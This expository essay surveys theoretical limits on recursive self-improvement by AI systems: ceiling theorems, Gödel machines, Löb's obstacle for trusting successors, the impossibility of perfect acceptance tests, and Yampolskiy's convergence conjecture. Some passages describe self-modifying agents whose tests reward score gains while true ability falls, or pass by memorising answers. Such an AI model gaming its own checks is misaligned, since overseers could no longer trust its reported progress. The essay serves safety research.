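The right side is the same for every $n$, so all the gains the system ever makes add up to at most $B - q_0$. For any size $c > 0$, at most $(B - q_0)/c$ of them can be $c$ or larger, so the gains must shrink towards zero. A system that starts at 60 on a scale with a maximum of 100 can make at most 40 gains of one point, or 400 gains of a tenth of a point, however long it runs.

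The gains don't have to shrink steadily. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, a simulated AI searches a grid of possible designs, and better designs can search a wider area. In one run, its design quality rose from 11.5 to 79.3, then to 173.4, and finally to 246.0, where it stayed while the AI's resources continued to grow. The second of these three gains was the largest. The author no longer endorses the model much, partly because it distributes quality among designs unrealistically, but the run is a fair example of what the theorem allows.

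Whether progress seems to level off also depends on how it is measured. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its gains shrink from 9 points to 0.9, as the theorem leads one to expect, but each step makes failures ten times rarer. Ord makes a similar point about chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential on that measure. A score with a maximum always levels off, so levelling off alone doesn't show that the system has stopped improving in ways that matter.

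### A compiler that optimises itself

Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code shows how small the total can be. Its second gain, 3%, is 0.15 times its first, 20%. If that ratio continues, the next gains are 0.45% and 0.07%, and the overall speed-up is

$$1.2 \times 1.03 \times 1.0045 \times 1.000675 \times \dots \approx 1.24$$

If the original program took an hour to process its own code, the final version would take about 48 minutes.

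The program gets faster at improving itself, but this helps very little. An optimising compiler preserves what a program does, so each new version applies the same optimisations as the original, only faster. Once it has applied them all, the extra speed brings no further improvement.

### When the set of possible changes can grow

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask what happens when the list isn't fixed. They study AI coding agents, which combine a trained model with a scaffold (the code, tools and prompts around the model). An agent may be able to rewrite its scaffold while the model stays the same. For example, it might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds, which would let it check changes it previously couldn't.

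Their criterion implies that an agent's gains must eventually shrink if the set of changes it can make is fixed. Only a growing set could prevent this. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set, but that each model has a ceiling no scaffold can raise. If so, progress with a frozen model must eventually level off, though it could still come in bursts before then. Progress on a sealed machine must also level off, because the set of possible changes may grow for a long time but can never include a program too large for the machine's memory.

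Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also write that a scaffold which expands while its gains shrink "still levels off". This is true in the sense that progress slows, but capability need not have a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, but their total eventually passes any finite number, although the first million add up to only about 14. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. After three rounds the two totals are 1.83 and 1.75, so a short record of shrinking gains is weak evidence of a ceiling.

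This affects how to read their own data, including a four-round experiment. They gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, up to four attempts at each of 55 real software problems, totalling 1,650 runs. They measured how much each later round added to the best score so far, where a score is the fraction of a problem's tests that pass. For Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. For Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then only slightly, to 0.033.

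Two other effects would lower the average gain even without a ceiling. The runs stopped once a problem was solved, and solved problems count as zero gain in later rounds. The problems that remained were also the harder ones.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on. But they found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. On average, each change was about 0.86 times the size of the previous one in the human sessions and 0.77 times in the AI-assisted ones. People commonly make large changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern could arise without a fixed set of reachable changes. To separate the two explanations, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that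 holds the model fixed and adds abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run it.

A system that runs more copies of an agent and picks the best answer still can't exceed the best single agent's ceiling, although it may reach that ceiling sooner. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different problems. In the experiment, they tended to fail on the same ones. A majority failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and there was at least one problem that none of the 30 agents solved in any round. All 30 used models from the same company, so agents from different developers might share fewer failures.

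### Mahoney's bound

Yampolskiy also describes a different kind of limit, due to Matt Mahoney, who drafted a formal definition of recursive self-improvement in 2008. Mahoney considers a sequence of programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ in which each program writes the next without outside information and each is better than the last at a fixed goal. He proves that the algorithmic complexity of $P_n$ grows at most logarithmically with $n$.

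The algorithmic complexity of a program, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The bound holds because anyone can describe $P_n$ by giving $P_1$ and the number $n$, with the instruction to run $P_1$, run the program it writes, and continue until program number $n$ appears. Only $n$ gets longer in this description, and it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. After a million versions, the program contains only about 20 bits of information that wasn't in the first one, plus a small overhead.

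Yampolskiy takes this to mean that the system could gain very little knowledge in practice. He is right about facts it could learn only from outside. A sealed AI can't work out the layout of a city it has no data about, however many times it rewrites itself.

But the bound is a poor measure of ability, because it ignores how long a computation takes. Given enough time, a short program can work out the best move in every checkers position and store the results in an enormous table. The table has low algorithmic complexity because a short program generates it. But a player with the table can move perfectly at once, while a player with only the short program might need years for the first move. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* adds that extra complexity doesn't guarantee ability, because a system could raise its complexity just by storing random bits.

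He does accept one limit. No program can decide, for every program much more complex than itself, whether that program will eventually halt, and a closed system can't overcome this by rewriting itself. But he thinks the limit is so remote that it would still allow the mathematics of an enormous civilisation.

Mahoney's definition also excludes every sealed machine, because it requires an infinite sequence of improvements and a fixed memory can hold only finitely many different programs. Mahoney was unsure that he had captured the idea of self-improvement. A mailing-list reply, *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), quotes him as agreeing that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program with a goal.

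### Equal scores, different behaviour

A ceiling limits how well a system can do on some measure, but many policies can usually reach it. Suppose a system may face a million situations, with two possible actions in each, and a test checks 1,000 of them. A perfect score determines the system's action in those 1,000 situations but not in the other 999,000, so $2^{999{,}000}$ different policies reach the ceiling.

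A test that covered every situation would still score some choices equally. In many chess positions several moves win, and a program that scores only the result gives a quick win and a slow one the same score.

A system at its ceiling may also keep changing if it accepts new versions that score the same as the old one. It can then move from one perfect-scoring policy to another indefinitely, and each move may change what it does in situations the test doesn't cover.

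## How a system decides which changes to itself to accept

A self-improving system stops changing when it can no longer find a change that passes its acceptance test, the procedure it uses to decide whether to adopt a proposed change. Where it stops therefore depends on the test as well as on its resources. Suppose two systems that differ only in their tests consider the same ten changes, eight of which are improvements. One requires a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement and can find proofs for only three, so it stops after three changes. The other accepts any change that does well in a quick trial, and might adopt all eight improvements along with a harmful change.

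The ceiling theorem assumes that a system never accepts a change that makes it worse. Logicians and computer scientists have determined fairly precisely how far a test can guarantee this, and how many good changes it must reject to do so.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

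Its initial program has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. The machine also starts with a list of axioms, which are statements in a formal language that it takes as given. They describe how each instruction changes the memory, what the initial program is, what the designers know about the environment, and what counts as a reward or a cost. They also define the machine's utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time $t$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

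$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E$ means the expected value.

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has observed in its own memory, so an invalid step can't get in. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

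$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep running the present program})$$

Once it has such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right side of the inequality includes the expected reward from other rewrites that the present program could still find. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a rewrite raising the expected reward to 150, the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and the machine should wait.

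Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The theorem also covers later rewrites, because the utility of a rewrite depends on everything that follows it, including any changes the new program makes.

"Globally optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its last program will be the best one that fits in its memory. Consistent axioms can also be false, and a machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

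### Where a Gödel machine stops

A Gödel machine may stop changing itself because it has nothing left to gain. Schmidhuber notes that if the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and then have no means of changing itself again.

It may also stop while better programs still exist. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a target theorem could be one of them. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs it can't find with the time and memory it has.

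This practical limit could come much earlier. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten instructions to choose from, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in $10^{20}$. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search could take about $10^{23}$ steps, or 3 million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to prove that this was worthwhile.

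Schmidhuber also allows a looser test, which accepts any rewrite that is provably no worse. A machine with this test could keep switching between equally good programs.

### Löb's theorem

To approve a successor that will also rely on proofs, the present system needs some reason to believe what the successor will prove. If both use the same proof system, the present system has to trust its own proofs in general, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

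Let $S$ be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. People who use $S$ normally assume that whatever it proves is true. For a single sentence $A$, this assumption is "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$". By Löb's theorem, $S$ can prove this only if it can prove $A$ itself.

In the simplest case, $A$ is the false statement $0=1$. "If $S$ proves $0=1$, then $0=1$" then amounts to "$S$ never proves $0=1$", which means that $S$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that $S$ cannot prove this.

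The general case also follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" but doesn't prove $A$. Then adding "$A$ is false" to $S$ as an axiom gives a larger system that is still consistent. The larger system proves that $S$ doesn't prove $A$, since otherwise $A$ would be true. It therefore also proves that adding "$A$ is false" to $S$ causes no contradiction. This is a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So $S$ must prove $A$.

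### Why a successor is hard to trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to create successors of the same kind, which repeat like tiles on a floor.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts an earlier example in which a machine may perform some action only once it has established a statement $A$. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine can conclude that $A$ is provable, but it can't infer $A$ from this, so it has to check the whole proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

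This case is easily fixed by letting the machine act when it has proved either $A$ or "$A$ is provable", but Weaver shows that this fix doesn't always work. Suppose the machine must prove that nothing goes wrong at any future step. It might prove that for each step $n$ there is a proof that nothing goes wrong at step $n$, and still be unable to conclude that nothing ever goes wrong.

A system deciding whether to accept a successor often has no proof to check yet, because the successor will find its proofs later. The present system also can't work out all the successor's decisions in advance. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, explains that a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The present system therefore has to rely on more abstract reasons for trust.

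*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. An outside observer who trusts the proof system can conclude that the agent never does worse in expectation than its default.

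Suppose the agent considers a successor with the same design but a better source of suggestions. It could try to argue that the successor will either take a safe default action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. To finish the argument, it must infer that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks that inference, so the agent can't approve a change that is obviously fine. Adding the inference as an axiom makes the proof system inconsistent, and the agent could then prove that any action is at least as good as the default.

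Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem, and also struggle to prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping the present program. Keeping it means continuing to search for proofs with axioms that the machine can't prove consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could "prove" anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program.

This doesn't seem to rule out every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine gets the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. It can prove that starting now is better than waiting, whatever its proof searcher would do while it waited. His example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is more doubtful, because much of the benefit would come from finding later rewrites sooner, and the machine has no general proof that those rewrites would be good.

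### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

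An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't assume that its next version's proofs are correct, so it can't complete this argument and presses the button. This limit prevents the paradox, but it also stops the agent from approving good successors. Any repair has to remove the limit without bringing the paradox back.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* constructs a similar sequence of agents that reason with probabilities. They can all consistently be certain that some later agent will press the button, even though none ever does.

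One reader of the post objects that the paradox requires an endless chain of agents. If there is a last step, the agent there can't pass the task on. Discounting, which makes later results worth less, may also prevent the paradox. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and loses a tenth of its value at each step, pressing it later is worth at most 0.9, so the argument for waiting fails.

Finite memory makes no difference here, because the chain is endless in time. With unlimited time, an agent in a sealed machine could wait in exactly the same state at every step, which is a cycle of length one. A machine with finite energy does have a last step, but the agent also has to take that deadline into account.

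### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is to use a series of proof systems. Let $T_0$ be ordinary set theory, let $T_1$ add the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ do the same for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven such rewrites, the agent is down to $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ would allow a million rewrites, but the agent would still reach $T_0$ and stop, perhaps with many improvements still available.

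Fallenstein found a more promising series, in which each proof system can prove that the next one is reliable and there is no last one. It works only for statements that something holds for every number, where a computer could check each number separately. An example is that, for every time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world up to $t$. An agent that uses this series can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares outline how to fit discounted utility into this form, but they consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

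Weaver instead adds the concept of assertibility. A statement is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it avoids a contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". The designers would have to program the machine to treat assertibility as sufficient reason to act, so some of the trust comes from them rather than from a proof.

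*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the difficulty extends to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

Agents that reason with probabilities may be able to avoid Löb's obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch some results based on it. They assume the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how it works inside. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could already have chosen the resulting behaviour.

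That result involves very little trust, since the agent makes all its decisions at the start. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, Demski and colleagues first assume that its separate choices never work against each other. They call this "bold and unjustifiable" as a basis for trust, and look for something more realistic. Under their assumption about the environment, a rewrite that makes the same decisions with less computation also counts as no better, which leaves out a common reason for self-improvement.

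### Why no automatic test is perfect

Tests that don't use proofs have limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any automatic test that always finishes with a yes or a no could accept every real improvement and nothing else. Such a test might be a set of software tests, a reward model (a program that scores another program's behaviour), or an AI reviewer.

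They show that it couldn't, even when the definition of improvement is extremely simple. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose a perfect test exists, and the current program scores 0. Now consider a candidate that runs the test on itself and the current program. If the test accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, and if the test rejects it, it outputs 1. Accepting it is therefore a mistake, because it scores 0, and rejecting it is also a mistake, because it scores 1. (A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

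The same kind of argument works against a search procedure that only has to find one improvement when the list of proposals contains any. It also applies to random tests. If a test flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on each case, a computer could run it with every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer, which would make a perfect test. Keeping the test secret may stop someone from constructing the bad candidate, but it still exists. The proof doesn't cover tests that involve a person's judgement, though this isn't evidence that people would do better.

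A system that tests changes to itself can accept a bad change or miss a good one. It can avoid the first error by rejecting every change, or the second by accepting every change. The Gödel machine is a more useful compromise, because with true axioms it accepts only real improvements. But Moser and colleagues prove that in the unbounded case any test of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. To show that a candidate is better than a current program that scores 0, the machine has to prove that the current program will never output 1, however long it runs. No sound proof system can prove this for every program of which it is true.

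The guarantees hold again if there are limits on the running time of each candidate, the number of proposals, and the time for producing each proposal. The system can then run every candidate up to the time limit and pick one that scores higher than the current program, if the proposals include one. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself. That takes longer than the time limit, so it scores 0. Moser and colleagues also verified their three main theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

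### How the test score can rise while the true score falls

These restored guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every change raises that score and lowers the true score, which counts correct answers however long they take. With six tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Test score | True score |
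|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version solves one more task quickly but stops without solving another that the previous version would have solved slowly. The test can detect the gain but not the loss. This happens without anyone trying to cheat and without any program referring to itself. If a system accepted these changes, its final version would have half its original ability, even though its test results had improved steadily.

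In this example the damage is limited. Any task solved in time also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never fall below the test score. Other imperfect tests lack this guarantee. If a program can pass by memorising the answers, for example, it may get full marks without being able to solve any new problem.

Moser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time with a longer time limit. In the example, with a long enough limit, version 0 would score 6 and version 3 would score 3. The researchers leave open how quickly ability could fall if the system producing the changes adapts to the retesting schedule.

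### Which results apply to a finite machine

The impossibility proof needs programs that may run forever without repeating a state, and a sealed machine with finite memory can't run such programs. If a program and its data occupy $m$ bits and it hasn't stopped after $2^m$ steps, it never will. A tester can therefore determine exactly whether the program stops by running it and counting the steps. This takes roughly $2m$ bits, half for the program and its data and half for the counter. A candidate would need more memory than it has to run this tester on itself.

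In principle, a finite machine with unlimited time could test small candidates perfectly, but running $2^m$ steps soon takes far too long as $m$ grows. This method also can't handle a candidate that fills more than about half the machine's memory. A practical system needs a much shorter time limit, so the bounded results apply to it. It can have reliable guarantees about its test score, but its true ability may fall with each accepted change.

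Finite resources don't by themselves remove the trust problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds even for systems that can write only proofs of limited length.

### Learning from experience

A system can also try a change and keep it if the results are good. Schmidhuber describes one of his earlier methods, the success-story algorithm, which works this way. From time to time, it checks whether the system has gained reward faster since each change, and undoes the changes for which it hasn't. If a robot earns 2 points an hour before a change and averages 3 afterwards, the change survives the first check. If the average since the change later falls to 1.8, the algorithm undoes the change.

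Schmidhuber considers proof more powerful in theory than experience, partly because experience can be slow. Fully testing a program's lifetime performance takes a lifetime, so a machine could test only one program. A short proof might show in advance how a program would perform.

A proof about the outside world is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof-based agent still has to assume how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber responds by including probability theory among the axioms. This lets the machine prove what it should expect given its assumptions, but doesn't show that the assumptions are right. The objection is weaker for proofs about a successor's code, which the system can inspect directly, and Fallenstein and Soares see such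 proofs as the natural use for formal logic.

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) design a system that starts with a small amount of human-written code and learns from experience, building models of its environment and itself as it operates. It keeps adding components and gives less weight to those that perform poorly. Nivel and colleagues assume that the system will never have enough knowledge or computing power to find the best possible behaviour, so they expect it only to do the best it can. They report that a prototype learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people by observing them.

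Nivel and colleagues call their system "bounded" because it is constrained by its mission, its limited resources, and a rule that it may never rewrite the code that manages its motivations. They want to keep the system within its designers' constraints, but protecting that code may not be enough to preserve the goals the code represents.

Such a system can adopt improvements that nobody could prove, but it can also adopt changes that have worked so far and may fail later. For example, deleting all backup copies frees memory and causes no trouble until a disk fails. The system's design may also never settle, because Nivel and colleagues want it to relearn old skills when its environment changes. As long as the environment keeps changing, the system has reason to keep revising itself.

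Coding agents that rewrite themselves today mostly rely on benchmark tests to judge changes, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well it will keep improving itself. Proof may still have a role alongside such tests. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that changes to a self-modifying system should carry proofs. She thinks advances in verification and language models have made this idea worth revisiting. For instance, a proof could show that a rewritten program still can't open certain files, while benchmarks measured whether it had become more capable.

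## Whether all such systems would end as the same program

A ceiling on capability leaves room for many different programs that reach it. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, nevertheless conjectures that all systems seeking superintelligence through recursive self-improvement would converge on one software architecture. If he is right, the design of the first version would hardly matter in the long run. His argument runs roughly as follows:

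1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Systems that start differently all reach this limit, probably by different routes.
3. Each system then makes its code as short as possible in order to run faster.
4. Only one program of minimum length has maximum intelligence.
5. So all the systems end up as that program.

Yampolskiy titles this argument "RSI Convergence Theorem" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), but he gives no proof and calls the idea an "intuition". He also names three cases in which the systems would not converge: intelligence might have no upper limit, several programs might share the maximum ability and the minimum length, or the systems might be specialists optimised for different environments.

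The exception for different environments may apply to general AIs as well as specialised software, because an AI with finite memory has to choose what to store. An AI that repairs undersea cables and one that runs a hospital would do best with different knowledge, so the best program for one might not be the best for the other.

### AIXI and a version that a computer could run

Yampolskiy expects the final program to be a practical relative of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI knows nothing about its environment in advance except that some computer program could generate it. It considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, the value of a policy $p$ is

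$$V(p) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q)$$

Here $q$ ranges over the environment programs that fit the observations, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $V(p,q)$ is the future reward that $p$ would collect if $q$ were the true environment. A 10-bit environment program therefore counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

No computer can run AIXI, because its sum covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter therefore also describes AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that would follow, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. To prevent inflated estimates from deciding the choice, it runs only the programs for which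 it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as every program it admits, when judged by these estimates. Its own code is very short, but choosing each action takes about $2^l \times t$ steps. If $l$ is only 100 bits and each program runs for a single step, one action could take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

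This makes AIXI*tl* an unlikely endpoint for a machine with a fixed speed. It matches programs that take $t$ steps but takes vastly more steps than they do, and an ordinary program that used the same time well might beat it. Hutter would have preferred a version that needs only $t$ steps, but warns that none may exist. He also accepts that a practical system would need special-purpose algorithms, probably many, to reduce computation. Two systems could therefore both approximate AIXI but use different algorithms.

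### Reaching the best program

Whether intelligence has a limit is disputed. One side, as Yampolskiy describes it, holds that intelligence has a maximum, and that agents that reach it differ only in speed and information. The other side replies that intelligence is the ability to find patterns, and there is always a more complicated pattern to find. On a fixed test, a machine with fixed memory has a best program, but a machine with twice the memory may have a different one.

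A system may also get stuck before it reaches the best program. Suppose programs are two bits long and a system can change one bit at a time. Program 00 scores 5, programs 01 and 10 score 3, and program 11 scores 8. A system that starts as 00 and never accepts a lower score will remain 00 forever, while one that starts as 01 can change to 11 in one step. Yampolskiy himself notes that a system may have to become less intelligent for a while if the space of designs contains local peaks like 00.

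With unlimited time, a sealed machine could examine every program instead of only the neighbours of the current one. But it would need an accurate test and enough spare memory to run it, and the limits on acceptance tests make both hard to guarantee.

### Shorter code is not always faster

A program that counts the 1s in a byte can check the eight bits one at a time, which takes only a few instructions. It can also store the answers for all 256 possible bytes and look up the right one in a single step, which is faster but takes more memory. Hutter gives the digits of π as another case where a short program is slow and a longer one is fast.

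A system that optimizes for speed may well make its code longer. The best compromise between speed and code length depends on how much memory the system has and how quickly it needs answers, and a sealed machine with unlimited time may not need them quickly.

The fastest program can also depend on the size of the problem. The standard method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a cleverer one takes about $c \times n^{2.81}$, for some constant $c$. If $c$ were 10, the clever method would be faster only for $n$ above about 4,800. A system that usually works with tables smaller than this would then have reason to keep a different method from one that usually works with larger tables.

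There is a surprising result in Yampolskiy's favour. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows that a single program can be both nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest for a given task. It starts from the shortest program that provably does the task and adds a fixed amount of code for finding faster ones. This code spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that other programs do the same task within some time limit, and 10% calculating those limits. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For an input $x$, the total time is at most

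$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,s_p(x) + c_p$$

where $p$ is any program that provably does the task within $t_p(x)$ steps, $s_p(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants.

However, the constants are enormous. If the proof about $p$ is 400 bits long, the formula for $c_p$ gives more than $10^{122}$ steps, which exceeds the $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits that Krauss and Starkman calculate anyone could ever process. With finite resources, a program that is nearly the fastest in this sense could be too slow to be useful on any input it ever receives.

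A system that accepts only provably equivalent replacements couldn't adopt Hutter's program anyway. Hutter credits the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that a formal proof of the program's correctness would also prove that the program's proof system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within that system, as it did for the agents that tried to trust their successors.

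### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's result covers only programs with a proof of correctness. Without this restriction, some problems have no fastest program, even approximately, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967 with his speedup theorem. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post, describes a problem for which any program that takes $t$ steps can be replaced by one that takes only about $\log t$ on all but a finite number of inputs. On those inputs, where the first program takes $2^{1000}$ steps, the second takes about 1,000, and it can be replaced by a still faster program in the same way.

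*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) explains the idea behind the proof. Blum's problem has answers chosen to contradict every program that would solve it too quickly. A straightforward solver therefore spends much of its time running other programs to see which ones it still has to contradict. But it needs to contradict each program only once, so a faster solver can store the results for the first hundred programs in a table instead of running them. A still faster solver can do the same for the first thousand, and this can continue without end, with each solver faster and larger than the last.

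No general procedure can turn each solver into a faster one, because no procedure can calculate how large the table has to be. A faster solver may also be worse on every input of practical size. Van Emde Boas notes that people who doubt the theorem's practical relevance consider a program worthless if it becomes faster only for inputs beyond $10^{1000}$.

The speedup theorem is a weak objection to Yampolskiy's conjecture for a machine with fixed memory. The tables eventually outgrow that memory, so some program is the fastest on the inputs the machine can handle. The theorem matters more for a system that keeps acquiring memory, since each addition might make room for a different best program. Even then, the problems in Blum's proof are artificial, and he also showed that other problems can't be sped up much.

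### Shortest in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for a task differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. This result, called the invariance theorem, makes program length a useful measure when the programs are much longer than the translator.

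The theorem doesn't determine which of two programs of similar length is shorter. Program A might take 1,000 bits and program B 1,020 in one language, while B might be shorter in another. This is consistent with the theorem if the translator between the languages is 500 bits long. Systems whose processors use different instructions could therefore shrink their code as far as possible and still end up with different programs.

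The systems would need a reason to settle on the same language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by considering how easily different machines can simulate each other. His method needed a stationary distribution over the machines, but none exists.

Ties are also likely within one language. If two instructions don't affect each other, swapping them usually gives another program of the same length. Yampolskiy could reasonably ignore this trivial difference by counting such programs as the same architecture. Ties are harder to ignore when the programs score equally on a test but act differently elsewhere.

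### Two AIXIs can behave in opposite ways

The choice of programming language also affects what AIXI does. AIXI's prior, the set of probabilities it assigns before observing anything, gives high probability to environments with short programs in that language. Changing the language makes little difference to pure prediction, because it alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit applies to the effect on AIXI's actions.

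Their main example starts with any computable policy, however bad. Suppose one possible environment looks completely ordinary while the agent follows this policy, but gives it zero reward forever after it first does anything else. Leike and Hutter choose a prior that assigns this environment a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and ordinary environments the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards and values lie between 0 and 1, so the value of disobeying is at most

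$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that disobedience leads to permanent punishment. It obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.1. Experience never changes this belief, because environments with and without the punishment look identical until the agent disobeys.

With this "dogmatic" prior, AIXI could follow a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, although random guessing would get half right. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is the unique best one for some version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* has similar problems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

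These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. Accepting only languages that have a short translator to and from some standard language might not exclude them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic language needs only about four extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one. Translating in the other direction takes more, but not much more if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". The choice of standard language would also need its own justification.

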